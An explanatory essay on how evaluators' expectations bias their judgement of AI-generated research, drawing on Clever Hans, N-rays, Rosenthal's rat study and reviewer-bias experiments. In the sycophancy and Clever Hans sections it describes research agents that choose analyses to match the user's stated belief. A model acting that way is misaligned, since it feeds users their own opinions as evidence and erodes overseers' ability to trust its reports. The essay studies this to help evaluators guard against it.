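# Observer expectancy and human evaluators judging AI-generated scientific results

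## What observer expectancy is and who judges AI-generated research

Observer expectancy is the influence of a person's expectations on what they observe, record or judge, or on the behaviour of what they study. Scientists have worried about it for more than a century, and some common research methods, such as double-blind drug trials, exist largely to prevent it. AI systems can now carry out whole studies, but in most fields a person still has to decide whether to believe the results, and that person usually has a view beforehand.

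Suppose an epidemiologist thinks that night work raises blood pressure. She gives a research agent (an AI system that carries out research steps itself) the health records of 6,000 hospital employees and asks it to test the idea. Overnight, the agent cleans the data, writes the code, fits a statistical model and drafts a four-page report. According to the report, systolic pressure is 3 points higher among night workers, which supports her hypothesis. The agent mentions in one line of the methods section that it dropped 412 people with incomplete medication records.

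The absence of those 412 people could be harmless, or it could account for the whole difference if they were mostly night workers with low blood pressure. The epidemiologist can spend the morning finding out or forward the report to her co-authors. If the agent had found no difference, she might well have checked the missing people right away.

The evaluator here is the person who decides whether to believe, publish or act on a research result. She is judging an expected result, meaning one that agrees with what she believed before seeing it.

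### Telling the biases apart

Researchers use several overlapping terms for the effects of an observer's expectations. In psychology, "observer-expectancy effect" often refers narrowly to cases where a researcher unintentionally conveys an expectation through small cues and changes how the subject behaves. The textbook case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Used more broadly, the term also covers errors that occur entirely in the observer's mind.

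Observer bias is a systematic error in what someone sees and writes down. In the blood pressure study, it would have happened years before the agent received the file. A nurse who knew that a patient worked nights, and thought night work was unhealthy, might have read a wavering needle as 140 when it stood at 136, an error that nobody could correct from the file alone.

Confirmation bias is broader than observer expectancy. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, describes it as usually "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", unlike the deliberately one-sided case a lawyer builds. The epidemiologist would show it if she asked the agent for a second analysis of older workers, where she expects the biggest effect, but never asked whether the night workers already had higher blood pressure before they started night work.

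People can test only for what they expect even when they have no stake in the answer. Nickerson describes a task in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and must work out the rule behind them. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then test only other sequences that fit that guess. If the real rule is "any ascending numbers", every test comes back positive and they never find out that they are wrong.

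The agreement effect is the tendency to rate a finished study as better made when its result agrees with one's prior belief. To test for it, an experimenter could give the epidemiologist the same methods section with the opposite result. If she sees dropping 412 people as sensible data cleaning in one version and as carelessness in the other, the result has influenced her view of the method. Some of the effect may come from how long people spend looking for flaws. In the two experiments of *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, people scrutinised arguments against their beliefs for longer, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. The experiments used arguments rather than research reports, but the epidemiologist also has to choose how hard to look.

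Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. Suppose a colleague plots the raw readings by hand and sees no gap, but the epidemiologist dismisses the plot because she assumes the agent's model adjusted for something. She could make this mistake whatever she believed about night work, even with a result she had never expected.

Sycophancy, finally, is a fault in the AI, a model's tendency to say what its user seems to believe or want. Researchers have measured it in agents as well as in chatbots. If the epidemiologist's instructions began with "I'm fairly sure night work raises blood pressure", the agent might choose, from several defensible statistical models, one that produces a gap. Running the agent again on the same data with the opposite belief in the instructions would expose this. Sycophancy is the closest of these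 terms to the story of the horse, because the evaluator's expectation changes the behaviour of the AI she is relying on.

### Expecting a result, and expecting something of its source

Two different beliefs could make the epidemiologist check the result less carefully. She may think that night work probably raises blood pressure, which is an expectation about the result. She may also think that this agent is usually right, which is an expectation about the source.

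An evaluator's expectations about the source and about the result are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but she can trust one and doubt the other. She might trust the agent and be very surprised by what it found, or she might think most AI-written papers are bad and harshly criticize a report whose conclusion she has believed for ten years. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for reluctance to take advice from an algorithm that one would take from a person. An expectation about the source can therefore cause too much doubt as well as too little.

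A remedy for one expectation can leave the other untouched. If someone hides the result from the epidemiologist until she has judged the method, her belief about night work can't affect that judgement, but her trust in the agent still can. Hiding that an AI did the work removes the influence of her trust but not of her belief. When volunteers in an experiment accept a wrong but plausible answer from an AI, nobody can tell which expectation misled them unless the experimenter varied the two separately.

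In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent preprints. The closer a hypothesis was to the scientist's own, the more probable and feasible the scientist thought it, and the less novel. This looks like expectation about the result, but it may partly be good judgement, since scientists who know their field are presumably right fairly often. The two are hard to separate afterwards because there are no known correct answers to check the ratings against.

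Bao and colleagues also found that highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, even though seniority made no difference to how they rated the ideas' quality. Every hypothesis in the survey came from a model, so we can't tell whether these scientists were prejudiced against AI or would have been just as reluctant to adopt the same ideas from a colleague.

Wanting a result is also different from expecting it. The epidemiologist could believe that night work is harmful while hoping that it isn't, perhaps because she works nights herself. *Of preferences and priors* reported four studies, with 4,010 participants in total, of how partisans evaluate politically relevant science. It found that what people wanted and what they already believed each biased their evaluations independently.

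### What a research agent does and who checks it

Google DeepMind's essay *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system built on a language model, with a goal and the tools to pursue it. The agent breaks the goal into steps, runs several processes in parallel, queries databases, writes code and catches some of its own errors.

Research moves from a question to data, analysis, a verdict and a report. The verdict is the decision about whether the estimate counts as support for the hypothesis. It is easy to overlook because it is often a single sentence. If a 3-point difference has an uncertainty range from 0.2 to 5.8, one analyst may write "supported" and another "inconclusive".

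Some agents handle only the middle of this sequence, while others do all of it. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied the output of the Fully Automated Research System, which generates ideas, designs and runs experiments, and writes the manuscripts. Starting on February 12, 2026, it ran for more than 417 hours and produced over 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. An evaluator who spent three hours on each paper could not have kept up, even working around the clock. An automated reviewer placed about three quarters of the first 103 papers in its "acceptable" band. In a way, that makes a human reader's job harder, since few papers stand out as obviously good.

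In late 2026, roughly three groups of people judge AI-generated research. The scientist in charge normally judges it first. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist interviewed for a Google DeepMind essay, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. Peer reviewers come later, when the work reaches a journal or a funder. They were already overstretched, and the same essay points out that good writing no longer tells them much about the quality of a submission. The third group is laboratory staff, who have to test at the bench whether a drug target or catalyst does what the agent's report predicts. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

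AI systems can review research too, but there is little evidence so far to support leaving the job to them. Bao and colleagues asked three AI judges to rate the same hypotheses that the scientists rated, and no judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. The judges were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, has the best data on how much checking humans do. It included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, nearly half of whom use AI every day. Those who reported saving time overall saved an average of just under seven hours a week, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

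Scientists spend some of that time checking the AI's work. According to Codreanu's figures, quoted by Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. Codreanu called this the "verification tax" in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. The kind of checking depends on the field, since a mathematician reads a proof, while a biologist may have to run a wet-lab experiment.

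About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent heavy users of AI. The figures are also the scientists' own estimates of their time.

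For observer expectancy, the bigger gap is that hours of checking don't show which results were checked. Spreading an hour and three quarters over everything the agent produced is very different from spending it only on the surprising results. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) comes a little closer to showing what gets checked, using over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise something in its output. They did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may also have checked some of the other answers without typing anything into the chat. Whether people follow up less when they like the answer remains an open question.

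### Where expectation gets in

There are four points at which an expectation can affect what people end up believing about a piece of AI research.

Observer expectancy can enter at measurement, when someone records the data, as with the nurse reading the wavering needle. An AI agent can now also be the source of the expectation, for example when it predicts that samples 3, 8 and 11 will respond to a drug and the technician who scores the samples has read the prediction.

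Observer expectancy can affect review, when an evaluator judges the finished work and is less critical of a method because the result seems right. The agreement effect occurs at this stage.

Expectancy can also enter when the AI produces the result, most obviously through sycophancy. But even an agent with no information about its user's views may favour familiar claims. Bao and colleagues found that all the models they tested proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no difference, less often than human scientists did. Gamble reports that about half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If both tendencies carry through to finished studies, evaluators will read more results of the kind they already expected.

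The last point is deference to the AI, in which the evaluator accepts the agent's answer instead of making her own judgement. Unlike lenient reviewing, it doesn't depend on her opinion about night work.

These can stack up, and a little arithmetic shows why that matters. Nickerson explains the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false)

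People tend to think about the top half of the ratio and forget the bottom half. Suppose the epidemiologist starts out 70% sure, and the agent reports support 90% of the time when a hypothesis is true and 30% of the time when it is false. (The numbers are invented.) The ratio is 3, and the report should make her about 88% sure. Now suppose the agent picks up on her opinion and reports support 80% of the time even when the hypothesis is false. The ratio drops to 1.125, and the same report should move her only from 70% to 72%. The report looks identical in both cases, so if she doesn't know about the agent's leaning, she will treat its repetition of her own opinion as new evidence.

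Checking surprising results more carefully can be justified. With the first agent, a verdict of "supported" is wrong about 12% of the time for a hypothesis that deserved 70% confidence beforehand, and about 57% of the time for one that deserved 20%. An evaluator who has time to check only one of these verdicts therefore has more reason to check the second. But this reasoning holds only if the starting confidence was well founded and the agent's errors don't depend on what the evaluator believes. A sycophantic agent's errors do depend on those beliefs, and they cluster in the results the evaluator is least inclined to check.

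The standard protection is blinding, which means withholding information that could influence a person's observation or judgement. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the staff who deal with them know who received the drug. Blinding also works for judgements of quality. In *Of preferences and priors*, some participants rated a study before learning its result, and their ratings served as the benchmark for everyone else's. With a research agent, there is more information to withhold, and it may need to be withheld from the agent as well as from the people judging its work. The epidemiologist could keep her opinion out of the agent's instructions. A colleague could show her the methods section without the result, or the whole report without any sign that an AI wrote it. She could also write down her own reading of the data before opening the agent's. Each precaution blocks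 a different expectation, but fails if the person or the agent can guess what is missing.

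## Clever Hans, N-rays and Rosenthal's experiments

Much of the thinking about observer expectancy goes back to three cases: the horse Clever Hans in Berlin, the false discovery of N-rays in French physics, and Rosenthal's experiment with psychology students and sixty laboratory rats. The questioners' expectations changed what the horse did, while the physicists' expectations changed what they thought they saw. The students' expectations may have changed how the rats behaved, what the students thought they saw, or both, and psychologists argued about this for years.

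### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years trying to teach a horse called Hans arithmetic, reading, music and the calendar. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot, and von Osten rewarded him with bread and carrots. Puzzlingly, Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, came to look for tricks. They watched different parts of von Osten, with one man assigned to his head, another to his eyes and another to his right hand, but found no tricks.

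Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then spent several weeks experimenting on the horse. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes asking the same kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present knew it. To test reading when nobody knew the answer, for example, he held up a number card that only the horse could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum.

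| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Next, Pfungst put large blinders on Hans and found that the horse needed to see somebody who knew the answer. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't.

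Pfungst worked out why by watching von Osten closely. People who asked Hans a question leaned forward slightly to watch his foot, and this started him tapping. They grew tense as the count approached the right number. When Hans reached it, they relaxed and their heads jerked up, and he stopped. In later laboratory tests, the jerk was usually smaller than a millimetre.

Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent over until 20, and Hans tapped 20. In the laboratory he played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while each of 25 people concentrated on a number. All but two made the same involuntary movements, and none of the 25 worked out what he was looking for.

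Knowing about the signal didn't stop people from giving it. Pfungst found that he still made the head movement when he concentrated on the number rather than on his head. Visitors who had learned what to look for watched Hans again and reported that there was no signal to see.

Two smaller episodes show how easily a precaution can fail. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right in tests where nobody was supposed to know the answers, but his groom was standing nearby and knew those four. In other tests, Hans wore an earlier pair of blinders that were too small. In 39 of these 108 tests, nobody could say whether he had seen the questioner. He was right in 72% of the doubtful tests, compared with 24% of the 25 in which he clearly couldn't see. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as if the horse's view had been blocked. Combining the two groups gives a success rate of about 53%, which makes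 it look as though Hans could answer without seeing anyone.

Hans's wrong answers did little harm to his reputation, because his admirers put them down to stubbornness, boredom or a sense of humour. They were most impressed when Hans was right and the questioner was wrong. One count, for example, thought it was the seventh of the month, and Hans correctly tapped eight. Pfungst found records of only seven such cases and attributed four of them, with varying confidence, to lapses in the questioner's concentration.

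Questioners' expectations affected Hans's failures as well as his successes. Von Osten believed that the horse didn't understand French, and for a long time Hans failed every question in it. Then the zoologist Schillings, one of his regular questioners, tried "Dis deux" and got two taps. Hans kept answering in French until the number 66, when Schillings began to doubt him.

Hans learned all this before Pfungst arrived, so Pfungst had to reconstruct how. Von Osten set out wooden pins, spoke the number words and gave Hans a carrot when the count was right. The pins and words kept changing, but von Osten made a small movement at the end of every correct count, so the horse learned to follow that movement. If Pfungst is right, von Osten trained Hans to respond to his movements while sincerely trying to teach him arithmetic.

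### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, named N-rays after the city. Many substances seemed to emit them, although green wood and metal soaked in ether or chloroform did not. To detect the rays, an observer sat in a dark room and judged by eye whether a small spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint had become slightly brighter. According to Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, physicists published at least 30 papers confirming the discovery within a year. Physicists at other laboratories did not see the effect.

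Robert Wood, a skeptical American physicist, visited the Nancy laboratory in 1904 and described what happened in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. His hosts first showed him a spark that the rays supposedly brightened. When Wood couldn't see any change, they told him his eyes weren't sensitive enough. He then asked them to say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right, and reported the screen brightening and darkening while his hand was still.

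The next experiment used an aluminium prism, which Blondlot believed spread the rays into a spectrum. The observer located the bright lines by moving a strip of phosphorescent paint, and claimed to place them to within a tenth of a millimetre, although the beam came through a slit 2 or 3 millimetres wide. Wood removed the prism in the dark, which made no apparent difference to the reported positions of the lines. Wood wrote little in his letter about who was observing at that point. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Blondlot himself insisted that he saw the same pattern as before.

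Wood also asked the experimenter and his assistant to say which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. This test is weaker than it sounds, because someone guessing between left and right would get all three wrong one time in eight.

Finally, his hosts told him that a steel file held near the eyes made a dimly lit clock face easier to see. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and his colleague went on seeing the improvement.

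Wood admitted that he had arrived doubtful, so his failure to see any brightening isn't much better evidence than his hosts' success. But his tests with the hand, the prism and the file didn't depend on his eyesight, because he knew what he had done to the apparatus and could compare it with what his hosts reported.

Tes' *Historic Blunders* adds a sequel that is missing from Wood's letter. The assistant wrongly thinks that Wood has removed the prism, and the rays seem to disappear. If the story is true, expectation could make observers stop seeing N-rays as well as start seeing them.

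Blondlot's side did have photographs, which seem like more objective evidence, but the brightness of the spark varied by about 25%, and the operator built up each pair of pictures from five-second exposures, moving the plate back and forth by hand. He knew which picture should come out brighter, and could have produced the difference without any dishonesty by holding the plate in one position a fraction of a second longer each time.

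Wood suggested a better test using two screens that looked identical. One contained wet paper, which supposedly blocked the rays, and the other contained dry paper. One person would place one of the screens in front of the spark, and a second person would take the photographs without knowing which screen was in place, the same kind of blinding used in drug trials.

This also explains why 30 confirming papers were such weak evidence. Suppose an observer is three times as likely to report a brightening if N-rays exist as if they don't. Five independent reports would then favour the rays by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1. But if the observers report a brightening mainly because they know when to expect one, a mistake the separate laboratories had all copied, they are about as likely to report it either way. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do thirty reports combined.

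Confirmations of N-rays nearly stopped after the letter appeared. According to a history of the affair that Hines cites, the French Academy received only one more in the following years. Blondlot kept working on the rays.

### Rosenthal's rats

Robert Rosenthal, an American psychologist, deliberately tried to produce the kind of mistake that Pfungst and Wood had investigated after the fact. In Utne Reader's *Great Expectations*, he recalls annoying his colleagues by suggesting that experimenters influenced their human subjects. Scientists who worked with rats thought they had avoided the problem, but Rosenthal asked how they knew it didn't happen with rats.

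In 1963 Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*. They gave 12 students five rats each, all from the same ordinary strain, to train to run a maze. They told six of the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The story was believable because the psychologist Robert Tryon had bred such lines.

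Over five days, the supposedly bright rats averaged about 2.3 correct runs a day and the supposedly dull ones about 1.5. The "dull" rats refused to leave the starting point 29% of the time, against 11% for the "bright" ones. Rosenthal thought handling explained the difference. The students with "bright" rats treated them more warmly, like pets, and a calmer rat may well learn faster.

That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the same students trained the rats and recorded the scores. Some of the gap could have come from students scoring generously or nudging the rats. The sample was also small. Although there were 60 rats, the expectations belonged to the students, and each group had only six students. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a page mainly about the real breeding work, describes the differences as small and barely statistically significant.

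Each student also had only one kind of rat, whereas a scientist testing a drug usually handles both the treated and the untreated animals. If she is equally gentle with all of them, her comparison may still be valid. The rat experiment didn't measure how often a scientist handling both groups would favour one.

The strongest critic was the psychologist Theodore Barber. In *Fact, Fiction, and the Experimenter Bias Effect* (1968), he and Maurice Silver reviewed 31 studies and argued that most hadn't clearly shown the effect, often because of faulty statistics. They also argued that where results did lean towards the expectation, student experimenters might have misrecorded or made up data rather than unconsciously influenced their subjects. Barber and several colleagues then tried five times to reproduce the effect with another of Rosenthal's tasks, in which volunteers judged from photographs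 how successful people were, and failed each time.

Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin replied in 1978 with *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects*, which pooled 345 studies. Roughly a third were statistically significant at the usual threshold, compared with the one in twenty or so expected by chance. The average effect was around 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, but it ranged from about 0.2 in studies of reaction time to about 1.7 in studies of animal learning.

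This makes it hard to deny that expectancy effects exist, and it makes Barber's five failures less surprising, since an effect this variable will often fail to appear in a small study. The estimate of 0.7 is much less secure, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and a small study usually reaches significance only if it happens to find a large effect. Pooling also doesn't answer Barber's question about how the results came to favour the experimenters' expectations, if the original experimenters both handled the subjects and kept the records. Using 0.7 to predict how far an evaluator's opinion shifts her judgement of an AI's report would be a mistake.

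### The conditions that let expectation in

The three cases have four conditions in common.

| Condition | Clever Hans | N-rays | Rosenthal's rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak or ambiguous signal | A tiny head movement that nobody noticed | Slight changes in a flickering spark or faint paint | Small differences between slow learners |
| An observer who knows the desired answer | The questioner had already done the sum | The physicist knew when the rays should appear | The student "knew" the rats' breeding |
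| Room for discretion | Von Osten decided how to count doubtful tests | The operator timed the exposures by hand | The student decided how to handle each rat |
| No independent record | Supporters cited tests without recording the precautions | The observer's eye was the instrument | The trainer also kept the score |

Hans doesn't fit the first condition neatly, because his taps were usually easy to count and the weak signal passed from the person to the horse. A clear-cut result can therefore still be biased if someone's expectation has already influenced whatever produced it.

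Removing a single condition can be enough to prevent the error. When Pfungst made sure the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans's accuracy on the number cards fell from 98% to 8%, although the questioner could still lean and nod. But these cases are famous because something went wrong, or because Rosenthal deliberately set up the error, so they can't show how often research done under the same conditions turns out fine.

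### How far the comparison with AI goes

A person reading an AI's report is in much the same position as the physicists at Nancy. The report's text is already fixed when the epidemiologist opens it, so her opinion can affect only which problems she notices. A second reader with the same opinion may miss the same problems, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

An evaluator can reread an agent's report, give it to someone who disagrees with her, or rerun the code, whereas Blondlot had to judge a brief flicker in a dark room. But the report may also include pages of fluent explanation, which can give her reasons to believe the result that she wouldn't have thought of herself. N-rays didn't exist, but many of an agent's results are correct, so an evaluator who accepts what she expected will often be right. This makes the habit harder to notice.

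Clever Hans is the better comparison for sycophancy. Von Osten rewarded the horse for answers that satisfied him, so it became good at satisfying him. Developers who train a model on people's approval run a similar risk.

Clever Hans couldn't do arithmetic at all, so a simple test that removed his cue exposed him. A research agent differs in an important way because it can often do the analysis properly, so its success rate might barely fall if the user gave it no cues.

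The cues also come at a different time. Hans had to see the questioner while he was tapping, so blinders stopped him from answering correctly. An agent can read its user's opinion in the instructions before it starts, or in an old draft among the project files, so hiding the user's reaction afterwards won't help. But written cues are easier to find than a nod of less than a millimetre.

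## How reviewers' prior beliefs affect their judgement of a finished study

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested for the agreement effect by giving reviewers manuscripts that are identical apart from the results.

### Mahoney's referees

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reported what was apparently the first controlled experiment on journal reviewing. Mahoney made up a short paper on whether children who win prizes for doing something lose interest in it once the prizes stop. Psychologists were divided on this question, and almost all behaviourists, who often used rewards in classrooms, denied that children lose interest. In the fictitious experiment, preschool children won toys for solving puzzles over four weeks. After a six-week break, the researchers recorded how much the children played with the puzzles without prizes, and compared them with children who had never won anything.

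Mahoney sent the paper to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a strongly behaviourist journal, and got 67 reviews back. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. In one version, the graph showed that children who had won prizes became more interested in the puzzles than the others. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two of the curves, so that the prizes seemed to have reduced the children's interest. A third group of reviewers got no results, supposedly because the authors were still writing them up. The remaining reviewers got ambiguous results, with a discussion section that argued for one side or the other.

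| What the referees read | Rating of the method | Recommendation | Pointed out the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Unwelcome results | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Ambiguous results, welcome discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Ambiguous results, unwelcome discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

Both ratings run from 0 to 6. For the method, 2 means "marginal" and 4 means "adequate". For the recommendation, 0 means "reject", 2 means "accept with major revisions" and 4 means "accept with minor revisions". One referee who read the welcome results called the paper "a very fine study", while one who read the unwelcome results complained of so many problems that "it is difficult to decide where to begin". The groups considered the topic about equally relevant, so the unwelcome results don't seem to have made referees think less of the research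 question.

The mistake in the last column was a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. The methods section described dividing eight children evenly into threes, which is impossible, and the results table listed twelve children. Of the 12 referees who read welcome results, 3 pointed out the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome ones. This difference is stronger evidence than the ratings, because referees can reasonably disagree about whether a method is "adequate" but not about an arithmetic error.

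The sample is also very small. If one more of the 12 had mentioned the error, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Some referees may have noticed the error but not mentioned it because it looked like a harmless slip in a paper they liked. The groups with ambiguous results don't fit the pattern neatly either. Referees who read the unwelcome discussion gave the paper poor marks, but only 4 of 14 pointed out the error, so disliking a paper evidently isn't always enough to make people find its errors.

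The ratings of the method are also weak evidence. The gap between 4.2 and 2.4 was statistically significant in Mahoney's planned direct comparison, but a test across all five groups found no clear difference. Agreement among referees about the method was only 0.03, where 1 would be perfect, although they had guessed it would be about 0.69.

Mahoney also inferred the referees' beliefs about rewards from the journal they reviewed for instead of asking them, so he may have been wrong about some. One referee who saw no results wrote that the paper would be worth publishing only if the rewarded children got worse. Such errors would probably have made the gap between the groups look smaller than it was.

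A more serious limitation is that all the referees came from the same side of a single heated argument. According to Mahoney's account, quoted in the textbook chapter *Can you trust the published literature?*, the editor of *Science* rejected the study despite three favourable reviews and asked him to qualify his claims about which areas of research they applied to. The request was reasonable, though Mahoney thought he had been treated unfairly.

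Referees who saw no results gave the paper an average recommendation of 3.4, slightly above the 3.2 from referees who saw the results they presumably expected. Most of the effect on the recommendation therefore came from referees marking down the version with unwelcome results. This is one argument for results-blind review, in which referees judge the question and the method before they learn the result.

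### Believers and sceptics

Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) avoided having to guess what reviewers believe. In one of the two studies that MacCoun describes in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), Koehler gave participants a weak or strong opinion about two invented issues. They then read research reports of high or low quality, and gave better ratings to the reports that agreed with their new opinion, especially if the opinion was strong. Because the issues were invented, no participant could have had years of relevant experience to draw on.

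For the other study, Koehler found scientists who already disagreed. He sent a report of a made-up telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics through their organisations' mailing lists. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, or roughly 74 and 39 people. In some versions the experiment found telepathy, and in others it didn't. Koehler also varied the experiment's quality, such as how well the researchers had separated the sender from the receiver and whether the judges were blind.

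Both camps preferred experiments whose results agreed with their beliefs. The effect was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though the difference between the camps could easily be due to chance. Even a real difference wouldn't necessarily mean the sceptics were more biased, since someone with good reasons to think telepathy is impossible also has good reasons to suspect an experiment that finds it. The written comments are more worrying, because most were negative and the well-designed experiments didn't attract significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed ones.

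In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 participants to predict a study's outcome before reading the report. Participants rated the method more highly when the result matched their prediction. They also found matching results more obvious and, less predictably, more interesting.

Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was carried out properly if they agree with its result, and become sceptical only if they disagree. *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* (Kaplan, 2009) reports a similar pattern in interviews with ten students who had taken a statistics course, nine of whom had earned an A. The students discussed a heart drug study, a diet trial and a telepathy experiment. None of them spontaneously questioned the design of the drug or diet study, but they often questioned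 that of the telepathy experiment.

That experiment had found an effect when the sender watched film clips but not when the sender looked at still pictures, so believers and disbelievers in telepathy each had a result to dislike. The method was much the same for both. Students who didn't believe in telepathy criticised the positive result, mainly because the receivers had chosen from only four possible targets. Two students who did believe in it explained away the negative result by suggesting that inexperienced receivers were just guessing.

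One sceptical student wanted 30 targets instead of four. Kaplan calculated that with 30 targets and 450 trials, a success rate of about 6% would have been as statistically significant as the published result. But the students who said what success rate would convince them gave figures between 45% and 95%. Better methods would probably not have changed their minds, even though their criticisms were about the methods.

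Wanting a result can have a similar effect to expecting it. In the experiment in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, researchers judged reviews of their own papers. They rated reviews recommending acceptance about 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those recommending rejection, although they gained nothing by doing so.

### Agreeable results and positive results

Journals call a result positive if it finds an effect or a difference. An agreeable result is one the reviewer expected. The epidemiologist expected night work to raise blood pressure, so when her research agent reports that it does, the result is both positive and agreeable. If she had expected no effect, a preference for agreeable results would conflict with a preference for positive ones.

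The experiments so far mostly concern whether a result agrees with the reviewer's beliefs. In Mahoney's study, both clear-cut graphs showed an effect, but in opposite directions, so a preference for positive results can't explain why referees favoured one of them. The sceptics in Koehler's study even preferred a negative result.

Emerson and colleagues tested the preference for positive results in a larger experiment, published in 2010. They wrote two versions of a manuscript about a fictitious trial of antibiotics for surgical patients. All the patients got a dose before the operation, and half got antibiotics for another 24 hours afterwards. One version reported that one of the treatments worked better, and the other reported no clear difference. Science News' *Journal bias* explains that surgeons were still arguing about which approach to use, so either result should have been useful.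 The team put the same five subtle errors in both versions and sent the manuscripts to reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. The reviewers knew that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, but not which one it was.

EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from an association of science editors, reports that the 210 reviewers who replied judged the positive version more favourably. About 97% recommended publishing it, compared with 80% for the version with no difference. They gave its methods section a higher average score, 8.24 against 7.53, although the section was identical in both versions. They also found fewer of the errors in the positive version, an average of 0.41 against 0.85.

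The experiment is more convincing than Mahoney's because it had three times as many reviewers and its errors were deliberate. But nobody established what each surgeon believed about antibiotics beforehand. If most of them expected one treatment to work better, some of the preference for the positive version could have come from agreement with its conclusion. The effect varied between the journals. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At the second journal, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

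Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, came closer to separating the two preferences. They asked 480 economists, 3.4% of those invited, to judge short descriptions of studies. One described an $8,000 grant for students from poor families, which raised the share who finished a degree by 6.6 percentage points in one version and 1.1 in another. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 2.9 in both, so only the larger effect was statistically significant. Some economists also learned what experts had predicted.

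Economists thought studies without a significant effect were 14 percentage points less likely to be published, and rated their quality more than a third of a standard deviation lower. The publication penalty was no smaller when experts had predicted almost no effect, although it should have been if the economists only cared whether results matched predictions. It grew by about 6 percentage points when experts had predicted a large effect. Economists seem to dislike null results in general, and to penalize surprising ones more.

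The extra penalty appeared in the economists' guesses about publication, but not clearly in their own ratings of quality, so they may have been predicting other people's prejudices. The forecasts also came from experts, and the economists reading them may have had different expectations.

Journals' actual decisions show much less bias than these experiments do. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* examined submitted trials and found that, after adjustment for quality, positive results had 1.30 times the odds of publication. The uncertainty range was 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with either no bias or nearly double the odds. Editors at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* accepted 21.3% of the positive studies and 23.0% of the others among 855 submissions.

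These figures don't disprove the experiments' findings. Researchers may submit a null result only when the study is unusually good, in which case equal acceptance rates could hide a bias against null results. Editors may also correct for their reviewers' preferences. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a 17-point gap in reviewers' recommendations leads to an equal gap in what journals publish.

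### Why some extra trust is rational

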